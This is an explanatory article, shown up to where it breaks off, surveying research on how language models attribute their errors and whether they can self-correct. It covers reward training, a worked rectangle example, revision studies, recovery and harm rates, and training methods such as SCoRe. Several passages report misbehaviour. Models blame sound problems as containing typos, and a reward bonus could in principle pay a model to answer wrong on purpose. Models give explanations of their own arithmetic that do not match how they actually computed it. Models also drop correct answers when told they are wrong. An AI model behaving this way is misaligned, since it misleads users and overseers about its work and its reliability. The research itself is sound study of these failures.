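# When language models blame the problem instead of their own reasoning: error attribution and self-correction

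## Where a wrong answer can come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For problems in mathematics or programming, most current models write a *reasoning trace* this way, which is the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. When the final answer is wrong, a model that goes back over its work may find the mistake, miss it, or write that the question contained a typo or that the tests were broken. Research on *error attribution* examines where such a failure came from and whether the model's account of it is right. Research on *self-correction* examines whether a model can repair an error by changing its own earlier answer or step.

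The *setup* is everything the model received or worked with: the question, the prompt, the data, the tests, the tools and the answer key. *Blaming the setup* means attributing a failure to the setup rather than to the model's own reasoning, whether or not that is true. "Blame" here describes only the text a model produces, not feelings.

### Reasoning traces and reward training

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model π that, given a question x, first samples a trace c from π(·|x) and then an answer a from π(·|x, c), so the answer depends on both the question and the trace. If the model misreads the question in the first line of the trace, every later line is conditioned on that misreading, and the model can correct it only by writing more text that overrules it.

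Developers improve these traces through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version, described in *ReSyn* (2026), a program called a verifier returns 1 for a solution that passes its check and 0 for any other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a well-known recipe in which the model wrote sixteen solutions to each question. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key, or the code passed its test cases, and on whether the format was correct. The algorithm then calculated each solution's *advantage* by subtracting the mean reward of the sixteen from its reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards.

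Suppose all sixteen solutions follow the format and four reach the right answer. The mean score for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update favours every step in the four right solutions, including any bad ones, because nobody grades the steps individually. If all sixteen solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update.

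Under this regime, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer. In some of the extra text, the model re-examined its earlier work. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one point in training, and in DeepSeek's example the model stops partway through a derivation to go through it again, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. A "wait" shows that the model has begun to write a check, but not that the check will find anything.

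The score is only as reliable as the answer key and the rule for matching answers to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls simple answer matching brittle, since a correct solution in an unexpected format can count as wrong. If every training problem has an answer in the key, a model also earns nothing for replying that a problem is impossible. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reward training could cut a model's refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%, and that mixing in 10% of such problems largely restored them. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model's detection of unsolvable problems fell from 34.6% to 4.1% after training on solvable ones alone, but a small Qwen model's rose from 38.8% to 62.6%, also without unsolvable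 training examples. Still, the incentive is to answer flawed problems, and it gives a model no obvious reason to call sound ones flawed.

### A rectangle, with and without a typo

A rectangle has whole-number sides, a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. What are the sides? The perimeter includes each length twice, so adjacent sides sum to 10. The only whole numbers that sum to 10 and multiply to 24 are 4 and 6.

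Now suppose a model takes the two sides to sum to 20. It tries 1 and 19, which give an area of 19, then 2 and 18, which give 36. The products keep growing until 10 and 10, so no pair gives 24. The model concludes that the problem has no whole-number solution and must contain a typo. It is right that no whole-number sides sum to 20 and give an area of 24, but that is a different problem from the one it was given. Every step between the first line and the conclusion is correct, so rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

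If the area were 26, the problem really would be impossible. The sides can be written as 5 + d and 5 − d, and their product, 25 − d², never exceeds 25, even if the sides aren't whole numbers. But the model that misreads the perimeter would also report a typo here, because 26 falls in the same gap between 19 and 36. It would be right by luck, and anyone who looked only at its verdict would credit it with spotting the flaw.

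*Paired problems* are two versions of one problem, one sound and one made impossible by a small change. They are useful because we can check which version is sound without relying on the model. Here, 4 and 6 solve the sound version, and we can use the formula 25 − d² to prove that the other is impossible.

### Six places to look

On the model's side, the simplest failure is a wrong step, as when the model correctly gets a sum of 10 but then multiplies 4 by 6 and gets 26. The model can also misread the question, as in the rectangle story, and still do every later step correctly. In other cases, it understands the question but the work is beyond its ability. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) gives the example of multiplication, where models fail quickly as the numbers grow.

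How often each occurs depends on the model and the task. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes 42% of the failures that remained under one reasoning method to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem and 21.5% to computation. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models classify their own errors on school mathematics. Misinterpretation made up 44% of the errors for DeepSeek-Chat, 38% for Claude 3 Haiku and 25% for GPT-3.5. These self-assigned labels are weak evidence about any one error, but both breakdowns suggest that misreading is common enough to be treated as a separate category.

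In the setup, the question may be flawed, like the rectangle of area 26. The answer key may be wrong, for example if it lists 5 and 5 for the sound version. A tool or test may also be broken, such as a checker that expects "4 and 6" and rejects "6 and 4". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term *task validity* for whether a task is possible and properly set up, and *outcome validity* for whether the grading is sound. A problem can have one kind of validity without the other.

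More parts can break when the model works as an *agent*, using tools over many steps. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) lists the instruction, files, dependencies, tools, execution environment, reference solution and verifier as possible sources of failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes cases that the benchmark had recorded as agent failures, including web tasks that ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. Audits find faults in questions and answer keys often enough that a model's complaint about the setup is worth checking.

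Several of these can go wrong at once. A model that answers "5 and 5" to the rectangle of area 26 was given a flawed question and also failed to notice the flaw. In *CARE*, which describes customer-service agents at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) assign such cases according to the earliest defect. If it lies in a tool or another component, they send the case there for repair, even when the model erred later, because its later decisions rested on a corrupted state. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair, but it doesn't excuse the model's later errors.

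### Four combinations of fault and blame

Peng and colleagues distinguish between two dimensions, whether a problem has a solution and whether a given model can find it. A similar distinction helps in analyzing blame. Separating the true state of the problem from what the model writes about the failure gives four combinations.

| | The model faults its own reasoning | The model faults the setup |
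|---|---|---|
| **The problem is sound** | Correct: "I took the sides to sum to 20; they sum to 10." | Wrong: it blames a sound setup. "Area 24 must be a typo." |
| **The problem is flawed** | Wrong: it blames itself for a flawed setup. "Area 26 should work; I must have slipped." | Correct: "No rectangle of perimeter 20 has area 26." |

A model raises a *false alarm* when it calls a sound problem flawed or unsolvable. The opposite error, blaming itself for a flawed setup, gets less attention but can do as much damage. For example, an answer key might wrongly list 5 and 5, leading a user to tell the model that its answer of 4 and 6 is wrong. If the model then claims to find a mistake in its work, it gives up a correct answer.

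The table omits the case in which the model answers without faulting anything. If the problem is sound, the answer is either right or an unnoticed error. If the problem is flawed, the model has answered as if it were sound, which is a *missed flaw*.

A real reply can fit more than one of these categories. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems and required each reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the reply stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved", as if a model wrote that the area cannot be 26, found 4 and 6 for an area of 24, and reported "solved". Software that reads only the status would miss the flaw, even though the prose states it. By contrast,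 the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of computing by hand. Its 10 rejections of flawed problems therefore reflect limits of ability, even though they look like detected flaws.

### Detection, localisation, attribution, repair

Li divides self-correction into three tasks. *Error detection* is judging that a solution contains a mistake, *error localisation* is naming the first wrong step, and *correction* is producing a new solution with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues add a stage, attribution, between confirming a failure and repairing it, reasoning that a confirmed failure does not yet mean the model should change. When a model goes through all four stages (detection, localisation, attribution and repair) without new information from tools, people, answer keys or other models, this is called *intrinsic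 self-correction*.

In the misread rectangle example, the model detects that something doesn't fit but doesn't trace the problem back to its first line, so it blames the question and finds nothing to fix in its own reasoning. Early errors that only show up later are a general problem. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a model to find its own mistake, and the prompt includes a warning that a misreading "can look fine for several follow-on steps" before the wrong answer exposes it.

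Each stage calls for something different. To detect an error it can be enough to see that two statements conflict, or that a result is absurd. Localisation requires going back through the trace, and attribution requires comparing the trace with the question. Repair requires the ability to solve the problem, which the model may never have had. The measurements bear this out:

- *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a small classifier on a model's internal activations to flag 178 genuine arithmetic errors. Prompting the model to look again repaired at most 11.8% of them.
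- In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when it learned only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when it also received hints about the suspect passages.
- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models to read logs of failed teamwork between agents. On the longer logs, of 29 steps on average, Claude Opus 5 named the responsible agent 82% of the time and the responsible step 36% of the time. An agent may act at many steps, so the culprit is an easier target than the moment.

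A model can correct a wrong answer without detecting the error. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. A model that solves a problem again may read "perimeter" correctly the second time without ever saying what it got wrong the first time. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to detect errors, because Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

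### What a model writes about a cause, and the cause

A model generates an explanation of its own error in the same way it generates an answer, so the explanation may be accurate but isn't guaranteed to be. The clearest demonstration comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it correctly added 36 and 59. One path in the network approximated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

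Explanations of failures have the same weakness. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short student essays to their writers' ages, revealed the true ages and asked for an explanation. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the setup. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it was also the least accurate when it saw the essays without any context, at 23% where guessing gives 33%, and the most confident. The study is small, it identified blame by matching word patterns, and the 603 explanations include sessions in which the model had been right, but it is enough to show that a model can criticise its own reasoning fluently and still judge poorly.

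A model's internal activations sometimes contain information about an error that its written answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models, and the classifiers identified the failing step far more often than the models' answers did. On the shorter logs, the classifier for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step 48% of the time, compared with at most 14% for direct prompting. The classifiers had learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap may reflect that extra training.

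To establish a cause, then, researchers have to change something and see whether the outcome changes. *DeFA* (2026) defines the root error of a failed run as the step at which a correct alternative would have made the run succeed, though it relies on a language model to judge this from the log. Where possible, Jiang and colleagues replay the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. When the replay cannot isolate one cause, they record several causes or none. For the misread rectangle, researchers could keep the question unchanged, replace the first line of the trace with "the two sides sum to 10", and let the model continue. If it now regularly arrives at 4 and 6, the misreading caused the failure, even if the model blamed a typo.

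## Asking a model to revise its own answer

The most direct test of self-correction is to show a model its first answer and ask it to check its work. The experimenter then compares the first and second answers with the answer key. In the intrinsic version, the model receives no other information, not even a hint about whether its first answer was right.

One good reason to expect gains from revision is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Confirming that a rectangle with sides of 4 and 6 has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24 takes a line of arithmetic, while finding the sides from those two numbers takes algebra or a search. If checking is also easier for language models, a second pass should catch mistakes made in the first.

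Asking a model to revise its own answer may not help, because the same model does the checking. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. A model that still takes "perimeter" to mean the sum of two sides when it reviews its work will reject 4 and 6 because they don't sum to 20. The instruction to review also shifts the probabilities of the text that follows, and Huang and colleagues argue that it can lead the model away from a good first answer.

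In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) turn this doubt into a prediction that, without outside information, a model that conditions on its own earlier answer cannot become less uncertain about the right one. This claim is too strong to serve as a proof for mathematics, because the wording of a problem like the rectangle one already determines its answer. The model has all the information it needs and lacks only the right computation. A second pass might supply that computation, so theory doesn't settle whether revision helps.

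### Early gains that came from the answer key

By 2023 several research groups had reported large improvements from self-review. Huang and colleagues reran those groups' methods on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in GSM8K, the general multiple-choice questions in CommonSenseQA, and the factual questions in HotpotQA. The model answered each question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds of review and revision.

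In the original experiments, a program checked the model's answer against the answer key after each round and stopped as soon as the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with this setup, then removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revision, key stops the loop | Two rounds of revision, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
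| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, the loop never reopens a right answer, and the model can keep guessing until it succeeds. This helps a great deal on multiple-choice questions, where each failed round can rule out an option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it spoiled a right one more often than it corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They tried three wordings of the review instruction on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved on the accuracy of the first answers. With 200 questions per test, GPT-4-Turbo's losses of a point or two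 could be noise, but Llama 2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K is too large to be noise.

Other reported gains had different explanations. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, but debate using nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. On a writing task with required words, an earlier study had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt and scored 81.8 without revision. Revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1.

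Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these objections into a test for all self-correction studies. They argued that a fair experiment starts from the *best-possible initial response*, where the first attempt has any instruction, tool or training available to the revision. Otherwise the revision gets credit for fixing errors that the experimenter caused by withholding that help. They found no major study that passed this test and showed prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks.

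Kamoi and colleagues did allow for exceptions. If a question asks for several politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, anyone can verify a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic. They identify the review step as the bottleneck, because models could use reliable feedback but could rarely generate it about their own work.

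### The arithmetic of a second pass

Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the net effect of corrections and new errors. The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The *harm rate*, h, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a fraction a of them right at first. It then has aN right answers and (1 − a)N wrong ones. Revision turns r(1 − a)N wrong answers into right ones and h·aN right answers into wrong ones. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives an identity:

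change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, got 230 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right on its first attempt, or 17.4%. When it revised its answers, it corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and changed 44 of the 230 right ones to wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. The net gain was 337 correct answers, or about 25.5 percentage points.

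At the same two rates, a model that starts at 95% accuracy loses about 16 points overall. Only 5% of its answers are wrong, so recovery adds 0.05 × 35.0, or about 1.8 points, while harm removes 0.95 × 19.1, or about 18.1 points. Gains and losses cancel at a starting accuracy of r / (r + h), where r is the recovery rate and h is the harm rate. This break-even point is close to 65% here, and revision at these rates improves accuracy only for models that start below it.

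In practice, harm and recovery rates change as models get better. In Zhang's GSM8K results, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 also spoiled 44 answers, but it started with 1,049 right ones, so its harm rate was only 4.2%. With a recovery rate of 48.1%, its break-even point was about 92%. It started at 79.5% accuracy and gained 6.5 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, just above its own break-even point of about 91.5%. It repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, a net loss of four. A model that starts at 99% and repairs half of its errors needs a harm rate of about 0.5% or less to avoid losing accuracy.

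### Eighty-two settings, and a weak starting point

Zhang's study covers 29 open-weight models and 82 combinations of model and task. Besides GSM8K, the tasks are BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Revision raised one Qwen coding model's accuracy on Corr2Cause by 27.6 points, but lowered the accuracy of Mistral's Devstral 2 on BoolQ from 91.4% to 30.5%.

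The wording of the instruction also mattered. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and tried five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the more forceful instructions to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. Zhang gives no error margins for this comparison, which covers only one task.

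Because revision can help or hurt, Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict which answers to revise. The gates used features of the first response, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with a gate. On Corr2Cause, however, the gate for the Qwen coding model blocked every revision and so lost the entire 27.6-point gain from revising. Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.0% on GSM8K by revising everything and 43.6% with a gate, so nearly all of its improvement came from revision. Zhang also recorded a chosen policy for each setting (keep, revise or use the gate), but in 10 of the 82 settings that policy gave lower accuracy than keeping the first answers.

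Zhang acknowledges that these results should be read with caution. The surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions not used to fit or select it. Zhang rechecked individual answers in only two GSM8K runs and did not use the same prompts and length limits for all the models. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

A more basic problem is that Zhang's starting scores on GSM8K are far below those in another study. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama-3.1-8B at 81.6% on a sample of the same problems, against Zhang's 17.4%. The gaps are similar for larger models, with Llama-3.1-70B at 90.6% against Zhang's 35.5% and Qwen2.5-72B at 91.1% against 40.9%. Prompts that request only a final answer could explain the low scores, as could tight length limits, such as the 256 tokens allowed for one of Zhang's models. Either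 way, Llama's first answers were far from its best, and much of its 25.5-point gain may come from a second chance to do work that an ordinary prompt would have produced the first time. The example correctly shows how the two rates combine, but it is poor evidence that Llama can find its own errors.

Tie and colleagues' own results have a similar weakness. They compared 11 correction methods and found average gains, the largest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One self-review method raised the average GPQA score from 18.6% to 40.7%. In its usual form, GPQA offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or the scoring, and revision may have corrected that problem.

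### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second pass to help, and it usually did. Their clearest case is satisfiability (SAT), in which the model receives a logical formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" and must assign true or false to each letter so that the whole formula is true. Finding an assignment can require a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each bracket contains something true.

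They also used the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions without that shortcut. For both tasks, their four-way breakdown of answers gives the recovery rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and the harm rate, which is the share of initially right answers that became wrong.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery / harm | HLE accuracy | HLE recovery / harm |
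|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% / under 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% / under 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0 → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

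Every model improved on both tasks, but on HLE only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and kept almost all of their right ones. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because few of its original answers were right. If it had started at 50% accuracy and corrected and abandoned answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen by more than 30 points.

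The same pattern appeared within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each sub-task, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a sub-task required. In the word game Codenames, which offers no clear way to check a clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

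The accuracy losses Zhang reports and the gains Stav and colleagues report are therefore compatible. On BoolQ, most of Zhang's models started above 80%, and checking whether a passage supports "yes" requires much the same reading as answering the question did. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, corrected 35% of its BoolQ errors and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it started at 89.3% and so had far more right answers to lose than errors to correct. The SAT problems could be checked mechanically, and the initial answers included enough errors for revision to help. Anyone deciding whether to add a revision step can estimate how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right ones on a sample of the actual task, which is more useful than a general conclusion about whether models can self-correct.

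Stav and colleagues showed that a second pass can improve on a single answer. They did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as generating several answers and taking a vote, so their results don't show whether revision is the best use of that time.

### Training a model to revise

If prompting alone is unreliable, developers can try to train models to correct themselves. An obvious way is to train a model to imitate successful repairs of wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training on successful repairs, the drop grew from 11.2 points to 14.2. The examples showed only wrong answers becoming right, so they didn't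 teach the model when to leave an answer alone. Another training set paired wrong answers with correct solutions and included examples of right answers staying right. The model trained on it stopped correcting anything and scored the same on both attempts.

Kumar and colleagues identified two failure modes behind such results. In *distribution shift*, the model learns to correct the mistakes in its training examples, which an earlier version of itself made, but not the mistakes it makes after training. In *behaviour collapse*, it learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Collapse also occurs with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the second attempt gets the same reward whether the model keeps a right answer or corrects a wrong one.

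Their method, SCoRe, tackles both problems by training the model on its own fresh attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and penalizes first answers that drift from those of the original model, which prevents the model from moving all the improvement into its first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The bonus is therefore α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for spoiling a right one, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

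With this bonus, a model could in principle earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, and Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. Their results showed no sign of this behavior, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

After SCoRe training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Revision had lowered its score by 11.2 points before training and now raised it by 4.4, a headline improvement of 15.6 points. Most of that improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. Calculated from the published shares, the harm rate fell from about 30% to 2.3%, while the recovery rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Removing either stage one or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision. On HumanEval, a programming test,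 a similarly trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, which many studies don't do. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gained 7.4 points. Drawing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5 points, so for this trained model, revising was a better use of half the budget than drawing more solutions.

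*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the same incentives by giving the highest reward to a successful repair, followed by a failed attempt to repair a wrong answer, a needless revision of a right answer, and finally a harmful revision. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines a method in which small models learn from their own revisions. It reports that the method works only when a model is capable enough to make more useful corrections than harmful changes. The same condition applies to revision itself, and it helps explain why a 1-billion-parameter model benefited much less from the training than larger ones.

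### Models that already reason at length

Models trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces often re-examine their work before answering. Tie and colleagues found that additional correction methods improved such models little, and suggest that the built-in checking leaves fewer errors to correct. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, a second pass changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.8% to 95.3% on multiple-choice mathematics and from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about time. They found the same pattern in two GPT-5 series models.

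Zhang's panel includes five models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All five lost accuracy on BoolQ and gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points on GSM8K. Checking may be easier in arithmetic than in reading comprehension, but token limits may also explain the difference. In Zhang's record, about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first traces on GSM8K reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before they had finished. If the DeepSeek-trained models ran into similar limits, their second pass partly gave them extra time to complete the first.

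A model's built-in habit of checking its work is not necessarily useful. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces from three small models during reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o marked the places where a model abandoned one approach for another, as when it writes "wait" and starts again. These shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and usually coincided with lower accuracy.

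This doesn't prove that the shifts did harm, because a model is more likely both to change course and to answer incorrectly when a problem is hard. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their training improved mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points, so the result may not carry over to DeepSeek-R1 or the much stronger models of 2026.

Deliberately prompting a model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured a model's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, then asked it to reconsider. When uncertainty was high, this improved accuracy on mathematics by 8.4 points, with smaller gains on the crosswords and puzzles. The identity offers a partial explanation. Uncertain answers are probably wrong more often than confident ones, so there are more errors to fix and fewer right answers to spoil, and even a mediocre reviser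 can fix more answers than it spoils.

### Feedback from outside

Some revision methods give the model new information between attempts. A program can run the model's code and return the error message, or a search engine can supply a fact the model lacked. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that this helps when the feedback is reliable. Tie and colleagues tested one method, Reflexion, with and without its external tools. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 86.5% with no correction, 67.6% with Reflexion without tools, and 89.9% with Reflexion and its tools.

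Outside evidence can help a model correct more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its answers on three difficult question sets using two methods, self-questioning and web search. Self-questioning corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong, while web search corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would also give the model web search for its first attempt, since some of the benefit comes from having better facts rather than from correcting errors.

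Models often fail to fix answers that have already been identified as wrong. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with the answer key, GPT-3.5 corrected only about a third of its GSM8K errors. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their answers were wrong, some models corrected more of them than random reshuffling would have, while others corrected fewer.

When feedback is more detailed, the difficulty becomes acting on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check exactly, such as a required word count or words that had to appear in certain positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a small Qwen model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Llama-3.1-8B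 averaged 75.8%, slightly better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 72.6%.

Differences in first drafts did not explain the gaps. When models revised identical drafts to reach a required length, Llama-3.1-8B beat three other small models by between 42 and 77 percentage points. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and they were much less likely to recover after doing so. The two strongest models had almost no failures. Fixing a word count is a much narrower task than repairing a faulty derivation, but these tasks remove uncertainty about the feedback, so any remaining failures must come from how the model acts on it.

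### Why an answer changed

A model can repair some wrong answers by chance, without detecting the error. Suppose it has a probability p of answering a given question correctly and, when asked to revise, answers again from scratch. The chance that it goes from wrong to right is (1 − p) × p, which equals the chance that it goes from right to wrong, p × (1 − p). On average, the two kinds of change therefore cancel out, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. On 100 questions with p at one half, the model would be expected to spoil 25 of its 50 right answers and repair 25 of its 50 wrong ones, giving it a recovery rate of 50% without any checking.

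Tao and colleagues ran five models ten times on each pass and compared revision with independent regeneration. On multiple-choice mathematics, revision was no better for any of the models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the same rules, the average human annotator improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the second pass, while Claude fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. The models also became less accurate when they revised their estimates of film reviews' star ratings. People became more accurate, though they started from worse estimates and had more room to improve.

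When repairs clearly outnumber harmful changes, as they did on SAT, the second pass improves on the first, but accuracy alone doesn't show why. The model may have found a faulty step, solved the problem again with more room to write, or put a correct result into the format that the scoring program expected. It may also have drifted towards a common answer. Three of Zhang's models started at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, and two of them stayed there after revision, which suggests that they were giving nearly every question the same answer. A model that moved from varied answers towards that one would gain accuracy without understanding causation any better. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by giving a fresh attempt the same prompt length and token budget as the revision, and by asking the model to name the faulty step before it changes anything.

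Revision experiments provide even less evidence about whether a model blames its own reasoning or the setup, partly because their instructions tend to determine the answer in advance. Kumar and colleagues tell the model that there may be an error in the solution "because of lack of understanding of the question". One of Zhang's prompts for GSM8K allows the model only to keep its previous answer or change it. In one run with such a restriction, Zhang's scoring program recorded 432 replies as keeping the previous answer by default. If a model replied that the problem must contain a typo, the program could record that reply the same way, and the complaint would not show up in the accuracy figures.

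## Finding the step that went wrong

Revision scores measure whether an answer improved, but not whether the model found its mistake. To test that directly, researchers give a model a worked solution whose first wrong step they already know and ask it to identify that step.

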